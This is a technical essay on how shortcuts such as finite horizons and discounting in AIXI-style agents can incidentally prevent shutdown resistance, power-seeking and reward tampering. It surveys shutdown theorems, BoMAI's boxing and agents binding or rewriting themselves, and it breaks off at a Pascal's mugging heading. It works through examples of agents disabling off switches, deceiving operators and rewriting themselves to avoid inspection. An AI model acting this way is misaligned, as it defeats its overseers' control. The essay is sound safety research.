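# When crude approximations of ideal agents are safer than the ideal

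## Ideal agents and the simplifications practical agents make

Decision theory and the theory of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards) describe ideal agents, which have unlimited computation, weigh every hypothesis about the world they act in, and take the action with the highest expected value. Nobody can build such an agent. Practical agents plan only a few steps ahead, give less weight to distant rewards, ignore small probabilities, or estimate from samples what an ideal agent would work out exactly. Engineers adopt these shortcuts so that the agent can run at all, or run without using too much computation. A shortcut usually makes an agent worse at its task, but it can also, by luck, keep the agent from doing something harmful that the ideal agent would do.

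Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward for every step it spends working. Its off switch will cut the power after the fifth step unless the agent disables the switch during the first or second step, and disabling it takes one step that earns nothing. If the agent always plans three steps ahead, then at each of the first two steps it compares three units for working with two for disabling the switch. It keeps working, and the power goes off after the fifth step. If the agent instead plans ten steps ahead, it compares five units for leaving the switch alone with nine for disabling it, so it disables the switch. The three-step agent left the switch alone only because the reward it would lose fell beyond the three steps it counted. The example modifies a gridworld (a small board of squares on which researchers test agents) from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019),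 where the episode ends unless the agent disables its off switch within two time steps.

### The expected-utility agent and AIXI

The simplest ideal agent is the expected-utility agent. It scores each available action by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, then adding up the products. It takes the action with the highest score. An agent that acts many times has to compare policies, which are rules that fix an action for every possible history. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) calls the agent that does this in a known environment AIμ, where μ is the true probability distribution over what the environment will return. AIμ follows the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over its lifetime.

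Real agents do not know μ. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, therefore replaced it with a weighted mixture of all computable environments, and the result is AIXI. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the action that AIXI takes at step $t$ as

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} \left[ r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m} \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_{t+m})\, =\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

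The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program $q$ is one hypothesis about the environment. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_{t+m})$ is its output when it runs $q$ with the agent's actions $a_1$ to $a_{t+m}$ as input. At each step, the agent receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. The condition under the last sum restricts it to programs whose output matches the whole sequence of observations and rewards, including those already received, which excludes any program that contradicts the past. Each remaining program has the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the weight.

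The square bracket holds the total reward along one possible future, up to $m$ steps ahead. To its left, sums that average over what the environment may return alternate with maxima that pick the agent's best reply. The outermost $\arg\max$ returns the first action of the best plan. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states the resulting guarantee that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI across all computable environments under these weights, although another agent may beat it in a particular environment.

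### Why nobody can run AIXI, and why it still needs a horizon

The last sum ranges over infinitely many programs, and no general procedure can determine which of them never finish. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved the stronger result that AIXI is not even limit computable. This means that no program can produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on AIXI's action. One reason is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and detecting such a tie is too hard. Another is that, with an infinite horizon, the original definition of value is conditional on surviving forever. Leike and Hutter repaired the definition and accepted any action within a small margin of the best. That version is limit computable, but its user still cannot tell when the provisional answer is right. Hutter's own bounded variant considers only programs of up to $l$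 bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. It needs on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps, so the computation doubles with each bit added to the maximum program length.

Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to choose the horizon $m$, because the theory does not specify it. Hutter calls this the only significant arbitrary choice in the model, and shows that the seemingly natural option of letting $m$ grow without end can fail. Suppose an agent may take $l$ days of holiday after $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work, and only holidays bring reward. With a life of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. A longer life makes it worth working longer first, so an agent with an infinite horizon puts the holiday off forever and earns nothing.

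The usual alternative is discounting, in which the agent multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. This keeps even an infinite sum finite. In 2000 Hutter wrote that discounting solves the mathematical problem but "is no real solution", since it introduces a horizon indirectly. The 2003 article repeats the complaint that discounting adds a new and equally arbitrary time scale, 1/(1−γ). Hutter also considered a horizon that grows with the agent's age, as people of forty may plan for about forty more years, and found it practical but theoretically uncomfortable. Twenty-three years later Genewein and colleagues still list a horizon or discounting scheme among AIXI's assumptions, because the trade-off between near and distant reward has no unique best solution, so someone has to choose how far ahead even an ideal agent looks.

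### What a discount factor does

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35 percent of an immediate one, and a reward fifty steps away counts for 0.5 percent. With γ = 0.99, the same rewards count for 90 and 61 percent. The weights of all steps, 1 + γ + γ² and so on, add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The agent behaves roughly as if it counted the next 10 or 100 steps in full and ignored everything afterwards.

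The effective horizon is only a rough cutoff, since more than a third of the total weight lies beyond it in both cases. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) uses a stricter measure, the smallest number of steps after which no more than a chosen fraction of the weight remains. For a fraction of 5 percent, that is 29 steps at γ = 0.9 and 299 steps at γ = 0.99.

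The off-switch example shows how discounting differs in practice from a fixed planning limit. Suppose the agent discounts rewards over an infinite horizon instead of planning three steps ahead. At its last chance to disable the switch, working until the power goes off is worth 1 + γ + γ² + γ³, and disabling the switch is worth γ/(1−γ). Working is worth more at γ = 0.5 (1.9 against 1), but disabling is worth more at γ = 0.9 (9 against 3.4). The agent starts to prefer disabling at about γ = 0.72, where its effective horizon is less than four steps, even though the extra rewards from disabling begin only at the fifth. Discounting reduces the weight of future rewards gradually, so large enough rewards beyond the effective horizon can still change the agent's choice.

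The risk of shutdown itself works like extra discounting. If humans switch the agent off with probability p at each step, *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) multiplies γ by 1−p. A risk of 5 percent per step cuts the effective horizon at γ = 0.99 from 100 steps to about 17. For an agent that earns one unit per step, the gap between 17 and 100 units is what it stands to gain by removing the risk. (Elliott Thornley's first shutdown theorem, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates, gives general conditions under which an agent will prevent its own shutdown.)

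Whether an agent tries to preserve itself depends on the sign of its rewards as well as their timing. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that, for a value-maximising agent, death is equivalent to a state with zero reward. If all rewards lie between −1 and 0, AIμ seeks death, so a longer horizon does not push every agent towards self-preservation.

### MC-AIXI, a version that runs

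Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI, the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. It replaces both the learning and the planning parts of AIXI's formula.

For learning, "A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation" narrows the class of all programs to prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of the agent's input from the most recent bits of its history. In the paper's experiments, the trees could use at most the last 32 to 96 bits, depending on the task. Context-tree weighting, an algorithm also used for data compression, averages the predictions of all trees up to a given depth in time proportional to that depth. Averaging them directly would be infeasible. Small trees start with more weight than large ones, which preserves AIXI's preference for simplicity. But the agent is less general than AIXI because it cannot represent patterns that depend on bits further back than the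 maximum depth.

Computing the full alternation of maxima and sums takes time that grows exponentially with $m$, so MC-AIXI plans with Monte Carlo tree search instead. It simulates possible futures one at a time, records the average reward that follows each action, and spends more of its later simulations on the actions that have done well. With unlimited simulations, the estimates would converge on the exact values, but during training MC-AIXI was limited to 500 simulations per decision. At that limit, an outcome with a probability of one in 100,000 turns up in at most about one decision in 200, so sampling can act as an informal probability floor, a threshold below which a probability counts as zero.

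Veness and colleagues used "as large a fixed search horizon as we can afford computationally", which was 2 steps for a simplified poker game, 4 for a version of Pac-Man with a restricted view, and 12 for a small grid. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because over a long future useful information leads to enough extra reward to make up for the reward given up to get it. Over four steps it often does not, so they added forced exploration, a probability of acting at random. In Pac-Man this probability started at 0.9999 and halved roughly every 69,000 steps.

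Designers choose these simplifications based on computing requirements and performance, and making them less crude often improves performance. The Pac-Man agent scored better with more simulations per decision. In a puzzle where the agent must listen for a tiger before it stands up and opens a door, tree search earned an average of 3.97 units per step, while a cruder method that builds no tree lost 0.97. Anyone who wants a better agent therefore has a continuing reason to remove such shortcuts, along with any protection they happen to give.

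### Which failures a shortcut might block

Some failures occur because an agent understands its situation too well. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) recounts an argument by Ring and Orseau about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. A reward maximiser uses the box because it then gets the maximum reward of 1 every time, while its expected average reward without the box is lower. The argument covers AIXI as a special case. An agent whose hypotheses cannot represent the box cannot plan to use it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) draws a similar contrast between a simple learner, which merely associates high reward with the actions its trainers intended, and a smarter one, which works out that tampering with its reward signal would give it more reward and that a shutdown would prevent further tampering.

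| Shortcut | What it changes | Failure it might block |
|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon | Rewards after a fixed number of steps do not count | Resisting shutdown for the sake of later reward |
| Discounting | Distant rewards count for less | Paying a cost now to gain control much later |
| Probability floor | Very small probabilities count as zero | Sacrificing a great deal for a tiny chance of a vast payoff (Pascal's mugging) |
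| Restricted hypotheses | The agent considers only some possible environments | Discovering that it can tamper with its own reward |
| Sampling noise | Estimates carry random error from a limited number of outcomes | Acting on a slight or rare advantage of a harmful plan |
| Weak search | The agent examines few plans | Finding an elaborate form of reward hacking, meaning high measured reward by unwanted means |

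Every entry in the last column is a conjecture about a particular agent in a particular setting, and the same simplification can cause harm elsewhere. For example, an agent that plans over too short a horizon to consider the benefits of resisting shutdown will also ignore any harm its work causes beyond that horizon.

### A test for accidental safeguards

An accidental safeguard is a shortcut that prevents a failure, though nobody added it for that purpose. Researchers can test whether a shortcut prevents a failure by relaxing it, keeping the rest of the agent and its environment fixed, and checking whether the failure appears. In the off-switch example, the agent disabled the switch when its plan was lengthened from three steps to ten and nothing else changed, so the shorter plan had been preventing that failure.

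*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with this structure, though safety was not its subject. The agent could take 4 units of reward at any step or follow a six-step route to 1,000. It had full knowledge of the environment, and its search was fixed at ten steps and 10,000 samples. Only the discount factor, γ, varied. At 0.4 and below, the agent always took the small reward and collected 792 units over 200 steps. At 0.6 and above, it went for the large one and collected 33,000. At 0.5 it wavered, probably because the two options were so close in value that errors in the tree search decided between them. If the large reward had come from something harmful, a low discount factor would have kept the agent from pursuing it, but raising the factor from 0.4 to 0.6 would have removed that protection.

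A negative result is harder to interpret, because a second shortcut may block the same failure. Lamont and colleagues note that the search must look at least seven steps ahead to find the delayed reward. With a shorter search, raising the discount factor γ would have changed nothing. Such overlaps are common in practice. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis on a browser-based demonstration of these agents, typically pairs γ = 0.99 with a "pragmatically chosen" planning horizon of six steps, which covers only about 6 percent of the total discounted weight. Nearly all of the limit on such an agent's foresight therefore comes from the horizon rather than the discount factor.

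The agent must also be able to do its job. *AIXIjs* notes that an agent's policy becomes erratic with few samples and a random walk with none. A random walker will seldom carry out any plan, including one to defeat its off switch. More samples would produce useful and dangerous behaviour together, so sampling noise would not be a meaningful safeguard here. The three-step agent, by contrast, earns all the reward available before the power goes off.

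An engineer could also impose the three-step horizon on purpose, as a designed limit, and record that it protects the off switch. This agent would behave identically to one whose horizon protects the switch by accident, until somebody wanted to lengthen the horizon to improve performance. That person could learn from the record what a longer horizon puts at risk, but would have no such warning if the safeguard were accidental.

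An agent can also leave its off switch alone without any such restriction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the agent is uncertain about what a human wants, and the human can switch it off. If the human chooses rationally, the agent never has an incentive to disable the switch, and its uncertainty gives it a positive incentive to keep the switch working. That positive incentive would weaken as the agent became more confident about the human's preferences, even if its planning horizon stayed the same.

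## Theorems about short horizons and discounting

Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward at every step from step 0, and its operators intend to switch it off at step 10. The agent can give up 5 units now to prevent the shutdown permanently. It would then earn the rewards from step 10 on, which at step 0 are worth γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + … = γ¹⁰/(1−γ). With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, this is about 3.5, so the agent accepts the shutdown. At γ = 0.95 it is about 12, and at γ = 0.99 about 90, so the agent prevents the shutdown in both cases. The agent starts to prefer preventing the shutdown near γ = 0.916, where the effective horizon is about 12 steps.

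Discounting reduces how much the agent will give up to stay on, but it doesn't remove the incentive. At γ = 0.9 the agent would give up 3 units, and almost 7 if its work earned two units per step. The example also forces the agent to decide at step 0. If the offer stays open, the agent with γ = 0.9 does best to wait until step 9. The rewards at stake then begin at the next step and are worth γ/(1−γ) = 9, so the agent gives up the 5 units to stay on. If the offer stays open to the end, the agent accepts it when γ is above 5/6, or about 0.83.

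| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Most the agent would pay at step 0 | Most it would pay at step 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.5 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 12 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90 | 99 |

An upper limit on the discount factor γ therefore protects the off switch only if, whenever the agent could resist, resisting would also lose it at least some minimum amount of reward.

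### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, found a similar trade-off for a much wider class of agents, including agents that do not discount at a constant rate or maximise a sum of rewards. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

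The First Theorem covers cases where the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it prefers what it expects after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. Most of the theorem's six conditions are standard requirements of decision theory, such as transitive preferences, but two others matter more here. Backward Induction requires the agent to predict what it would do at the next step and use that prediction to evaluate its present options. This takes only one step of foresight, so a very short planning horizon doesn't exempt an agent from the theorem. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation means that the agent cares about the results of its interference but not about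 the interference itself.

An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but the Second Theorem shows why such agents are hard to get. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and its life can be short or long, with 0 to 5 discoveries in either case. Between lives of the same length, it prefers the one with more discoveries. If its preferences are also transitive and complete (for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent), it can be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life. It therefore has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long life.

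The Third Theorem brings in costs, and with them patience. It describes a life as a list of utilities, one for each step, which measure how far the agent achieves its goals. The list ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ stands for a life with utility 6 at the first step, 2 at the second, and a button press at the third. Besides completeness and transitivity, the theorem has two background conditions. The agent's preference between two options must not depend on which other options are available, and it must be indifferent between lives that have the same utilities and the same time of shutdown (Pareto Indifference). The remaining condition is Patience. Let **a**, **b** and **c** be any sequences of utilities, *i* the utility at some earlier step and *j* the utility at some later one. The agent is patient in this case if, for some positive amount *e* and some multipliers *k* and *l*,

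$$\langle \mathbf{a},\, i-e,\, \mathbf{b},\, j+ke,\, \mathbf{c}\rangle \;\succ\; \langle \mathbf{a},\, i,\, \mathbf{b},\, j,\, \mathbf{c}\rangle \;\succ\; \langle \mathbf{a},\, i+e,\, \mathbf{b},\, j-le,\, \mathbf{c}\rangle$$

where ≻ means "is preferred to". In words, the agent would give up *e* at the earlier step to gain *ke* at the later one, and would refuse an extra *e* at the earlier step if it cost *le* later. The theorem concludes that at least one of the following preferences must hold:

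$$\langle \mathbf{a},\, i-e,\, \mathbf{b},\, j+ke,\, \mathbf{c}\rangle \succ \langle \mathbf{a},\, i,\, \mathbf{b},\, \text{shutdown}\rangle \quad\text{or}\quad \langle \mathbf{a},\, i,\, \mathbf{b},\, \text{shutdown}\rangle \succ \langle \mathbf{a},\, i+e,\, \mathbf{b},\, j-le,\, \mathbf{c}\rangle$$

An agent with the preference on the left would sacrifice *e* early to prevent a later shutdown, while one with the preference on the right would do so to cause a shutdown.

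The proof compares the unchanged life, ⟨**a**, *i*, **b**, *j*, **c**⟩, with the same life cut short by a shutdown after **b**. By completeness, the agent likes one of them at least as much as the other. If it likes the unchanged life at least as much as the shortened one, it likes the life with the early sacrifice and the later gain even more, and transitivity gives the preference on the left. If it likes the shortened life at least as much, the same reasoning gives the preference on the right.

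For an agent that adds up discounted utilities, patience over a delay of *d* steps requires *k* and *l* to be larger than 1/γᵈ. Over ten steps, this threshold is about 2.9 for γ = 0.9 and about 1.1 for γ = 0.99. To gain 100 units ten steps later, an agent with γ = 0.9 would give up almost 35 units now, and one with γ = 0.99 would give up about 90. Any γ above zero meets the condition for some *k* and *l*, so the theorem applies to all such agents except those that ignore everything after the next step. Thornley doubts that an agent like that would be much use. Every action begins a new step, so the agent would never do anything for the sake of the action after its next one.

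The fact-discovering agent needs only a little patience to try to delay shutdown. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, whatever happens afterwards. It then prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. Suppose also that it does not care whether a shutdown comes immediately or after one more step without discoveries, so that ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ is as good as ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It therefore prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It would forgo all 50 facts at the first step, and spend the resources it would have used to discover them, to delay the shutdown by one step. A discounting agent has this preference whenever γ exceeds 50/101, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about two steps.

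These results describe how much an agent would give up to control the button if doing so worked. Whether it gets the chance to make that trade depends on how much interfering with the button would actually require it to give up. Thornley considers training impatient agents with a reward function that gives more reward for facts the agent discovers early, and calls the approach promising. But a more patient agent is both more useful and willing to give up more to control the button, so the approach works only if humans can keep the required sacrifice larger than the agent would accept. It also assumes that an agent trained on discounted rewards becomes as impatient as the reward function implies, which is an empirical question.

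### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad argues that the First Theorem leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. An artificial agent might similarly prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once asked. The request is evidence that carrying on could turn out very badly, which may be enough to make shutdown the better option. It also becomes part of the agent's history, and an agent that cares about human preferences will not be indifferent between obeying a request and obstructing it. Such an agent violates the condition of Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the theorem does not apply to it.

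Heavy discounting makes an agent less willing to give up reward to survive, but it would also weaken the effect of evidence that the agent should shut down, because a warning about a distant disaster would hardly affect its decision.

Thorstad does not discuss the Third Theorem, which has no condition about indifference to manipulation. A similar objection could target Pareto Indifference, since an agent that respects requests may rank two lives differently even if they have the same utilities and end at the same time. But if disobedience simply lowers the agent's utility, it becomes one more cost, and a patient agent will bear it when the later gain is large enough. Thornley raises this possibility for agents trained to dislike manipulating the button. The dislike might be strong enough in training and then give way to an unprecedented opportunity, or it might cover only the methods of manipulation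 that came up in training. The disagreement is therefore partly about how strong and how general a trained respect for human wishes would be, which neither author's formal argument can settle. (Tests of shutdown resistance in language models bear on it more directly.)

Thorstad also objects that the remedies sacrifice a lot of reward. Thornley and several co-workers developed one that trains agents to have preferences only between episodes of the same length. The training rewards an agent for making each available length equally likely and for doing as well as possible within whichever length it gets. In small gridworlds, the trained agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures. In Thorstad's example, an episode lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button if that lets it collect more coins, but the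 trained agent presses it half the time, however many coins the longer episode offers. The loss in coins can therefore be arbitrarily large, although with only two lengths the agent still collects, on average, at least half of the coins it could.

A low discount factor discourages every kind of long-term work, whereas an agent trained to be neutral about how long it runs can still plan patiently for each possible length. Discounting is also less dependable, because a large enough reward for staying on will outweigh any given discount. The size of that reward would not affect the neutral agent's behaviour, at least if it has learned exactly what its training rewards.

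### Power-seeking when γ is near 1 and near 0

The shutdown theorems start from an agent with given preferences, whereas Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what is optimal for most of the reward functions an agent might have. They worked with Markov decision processes, which are models with a finite number of states where the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. They defined "most" by shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way. One behaviour tends to be optimal over another if, for every reward function, it is optimal under at least as many of these shuffles as the other is.

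Turner and colleagues' main result holds for γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future and rewards along the way make no difference. Suppose the agent can stay forever in any of 100 states, one of which is being switched off. If the 100 rewards are all different, the best one falls on the "off" state in 1% of the ways to assign them to states. In the other 99%, an optimal agent avoids being switched off. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes possible. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward will therefore avoid the ghost, even though few of those functions resemble the game's own score.

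They define the power of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of how well an optimal agent can do from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[\, V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s) \,\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted reward obtainable from state $s$ under the reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for starting in $s$, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such rewards.

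Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 still does so when γ is slightly lower. The action may not be optimal, however, because seeking power can be a detour. In one of the paper's examples, the action that leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal with a probability of only one third. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others when γ is close to 1. They also note that counting shuffles treats every reward function as equally likely, whereas designers try to choose good ones.

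Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár later made a related argument about trained agents, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* examines. Suppose an agent in an unfamiliar situation can either shut down or move to a state it can keep returning to. For any reward function that favours shutting down, swapping the rewards of those two states gives one that favours staying on, provided γ is high enough. If training makes both functions equally likely, and there are many states to return to, shutdown will rarely be the best choice. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because trained models carry over what they have learned to unfamiliar cases, just as someone who has learned not to steal will not steal an albino snake merely because the situation is new. This objection does not depend on γ, so if it succeeds, even a far-sighted agent may accept shutdown.

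A perfectly greedy agent, with γ = 0, considers only the reward of the next state and ignores which states it could reach from there. At a fork where each path leads to one next state, and rewards are independent and identically distributed, it is equally likely to take either path, even if one leads to far more options later. But a greedy agent may still avoid shutdown. If it can move directly to any of eleven states and one of them is "off", then "off" has the highest reward with a probability of only 1/11, so the agent will usually go elsewhere even though it doesn't plan ahead.

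With even a small positive γ, options after the next step begin to count. Turner and colleagues prove that, for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, it tends to be optimal to keep more options open. This result requires a strict symmetry, in which the part of the environment with more options contains an exact copy of the other part. In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) adds that when γ is close to 0, a state's power depends mainly on its immediate options. With uniform rewards, a state that offers a choice of three next states has more power than one that offers two, regardless of where those states lead. For a short-sighted agent, power is therefore control over the next few moments. Such an agent might open a locked door or take over a control panel if that immediately gave it more options.

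Such an agent may well pass up more lasting power. In another example from the thesis, one path leads to a state with more power at every positive γ. But when γ = 0.12 and rewards are drawn from a distribution that favours high values, the optimal agent takes the other path about 91 percent of the time.

### BoMAI

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent that ignores all rewards after a fixed point instead of discounting them, and combined this with physical isolation. They called it BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. Its horizon is a designed limit, because they chose it to stop the agent from seeking power. (MONA, a training method tested on much simpler agents, also restricts how far ahead an agent optimises.)

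BoMAI acts in episodes with a fixed maximum number of steps and maximizes only the current episode's reward. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its messages, types replies and enters rewards. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps give zero reward. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then the episode's rewards are fixed, so taking over the world would not increase the reward BoMAI maximizes.

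This argument depends on both the short horizon and the closed room. If BoMAI also counted the next episode's rewards, it could gain by persuading the operator to do something outside the room that would raise them. If the door stayed open during an episode, BoMAI could influence the outside world in the same way to raise its rewards in the current episode.

Even together, these measures leave a gap, because BoMAI has to learn how the world works. One hypothesis is that its reward is the number the operator enters, and another is that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, even if someone changes that number later. Both fit the evidence equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. Under the second hypothesis, BoMAI could benefit from tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that eventually alters the stored number. Cohen and colleagues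 conclude that a safe arrangement of causes and effects does not guarantee safe behaviour, because the agent acts on its own model of that arrangement.

BoMAI addresses this by penalizing the memory its hypotheses, or world-models, use during an episode. Each hypothesis is a program that can use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during one. Its initial weight is proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1, so each extra cell lowers that weight. A program that only has to track what happens in the room can wait until the episode ends to simulate the rest of the world. If a program models actions as affecting later rewards through the outside world, it has to simulate some of that world during the episode, which should take more memory.

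BoMAI acts on whichever world-model is currently most probable. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead, so that BoMAI can learn from them. The probability of such an episode is proportional to the information BoMAI expects to gain from it, capped at 1, and falls towards zero as BoMAI learns.

Cohen and colleagues prove two main results about this agent. The first is that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the human mentor would. This assumes that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. In practice, BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside countless alternatives, so nobody could run it. The second result concerns safety. As β approaches zero, so does the probability that BoMAI keeps returning to a world-model in which its actions can affect its current rewards through the outside world. This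 result makes the same assumption as the first, and also assumes that any sufficiently accurate world-model of that kind uses more memory than the true one and that nobody has tampered with the computer itself.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about memory, and the evidence for that assumption is slight. Cohen and colleagues found that, among agents that had scored above the median on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea that modelling more of the world takes more memory, but we can infer little from it about a model that contains only a crude sketch of the outside world.

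The safety result is also asymptotic: BoMAI will probably act on a harmless model from some episode onwards, but nobody can tell in advance which one. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should learn early on that rewards stop when the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They also accept that BoMAI might deceive the operator with convincing but wrong answers, since it earns reward for whatever the operator approves. They do not consider this dangerous as long as the agent has no goals outside the room, because operators can then find such errors and try again.

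### A horizon that makes every policy optimal

A finite horizon can also remove the connection between an agent's goals and its behaviour. Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that if AIXI gives no weight to rewards after some step, there is a way of assigning probabilities to its hypotheses, called the indifference prior, that makes every policy optimal.

The construction relies on being free to choose which universal Turing machine runs AIXI's hypotheses. Suppose the agent has two actions, left and right. Leike's machine reads some extra bits at the start of each program, one for each step up to the horizon. If the bit for a step is 0, the machine passes on the agent's action unchanged, and if it is 1, the machine swaps left and right. Every hypothesis then has one version for each possible combination of swaps, and all its versions have the same weight.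 At each step, the agent considers it equally likely that "left" has the effects of left or the effects of right. It cannot learn from experience which is true, because the bits for past steps carry no information about the next one. Both actions therefore always have the same expected value, and what the agent does depends on how its program breaks ties.

Lengthening the horizon solves the problem here if the machine stays the same. The swaps stop at the original horizon, so the agent's later actions have predictable effects again and the theorem no longer holds. But a designer who knows the new horizon could build a new machine to match it.

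Leike also proved that for any deterministic policy, there is a prior that makes it the only optimal policy up to a finite horizon. This prior gives a very high probability to worlds where any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever, so the agent never departs from it. The policy could be one that disables the off switch at the first opportunity. Such priors also exist for an infinite horizon, but the agent may then depart from the policy when its expected reward falls close to zero. With a finite horizon, a designer can choose the prior so that this doesn't happen at any step up to the horizon.

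Nobody is likely to choose either prior by accident, and practical agents do not weigh all computable programs. But Leike's theorems show that a short horizon alone guarantees nothing about behaviour, so an argument that relies on a short horizon also needs an account of what the agent believes about the consequences of its actions.

### Horizons that move with the agent

Many practical agents, including MC-AIXI, look a fixed number of steps ahead from the current step, so their horizon moves forward as they act. Suppose the agent from the beginning of this section counts only the rewards from the current step and the next nine, without discounting. At step 0, it would lose none of the rewards it counts if it were shut down from step 10 on. At step 6, it counts the rewards up to step 15 and would lose six of them, so giving up 5 units of reward to prevent the shutdown is now worthwhile.

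The agent's preferences at step 0 and at step 6 conflict. At step 0, a later sacrifice of 5 units looks like a pure loss, because the sacrifice falls inside the ten steps that count and the benefit falls outside. If the agent can predict that it will make the sacrifice, it has a reason to stop itself, and would give up almost 5 units at step 0 to do so. It might, for example, hand its operators the only key to the off switch. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, 2014) gives a general account of this conflict, which is called time inconsistency. An agent avoids it only if the relative weights it gives to any two future dates stay the same as it gets older. A constant discount factor meets this condition, since each step always counts γ times as much as the one before. The agent with γ = 0.9 that waits until step 9 to make a sacrifice for its survival is carrying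 out a plan it already favoured at step 0.

In that example the conflict helps the operators, but it can also work against them. Suppose an agent divides each reward by one plus the number of steps until it arrives, a form of hyperbolic discounting. At step 20 it can hand over its work for inspection and earn 10 units immediately, or carry on undisturbed and earn 15 units at step 22. At step 20 it values these rewards at 10 and 5, so it hands over the work. At step 0, however, it values them at 0.48 and 0.65, so it prefers to carry on. It would therefore give up to about 0.18 units of reward at step 0 to make sure that it cannot hand over the work later, perhaps by rewriting its own decision rule. The same strong preference for immediate rewards that would lead it to accept the inspection also gives it a reason to alter itself beforehand.

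BoMAI avoids this conflict because its episodes do not overlap. It counts the same rewards throughout an episode, and its actions in the next episode cannot affect them. An agent with a moving horizon may avoid the conflict only because it mispredicts its own future choices, which is less reassuring. MC-AIXI's tree search evaluates later actions by the rewards inside the present horizon, as if the agent would still be using that horizon when it took them. The agent therefore does not predict that it will later choose by different rewards, and has no reason to prevent this. If its designers gave it a more accurate model of its future choices, it could find reason to bind or alter itself, even with the horizon unchanged.

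## Theory of ignoring improbable or costly hypotheses

Shortcuts can limit what an agent considers possible, as well as how far ahead it looks. Practical agents drop hypotheses that are very improbable or take too long to compute, whereas AIXI gives some weight to every program that fits its experience, however strange the world it describes and however long it runs.

### Pascal's mugging

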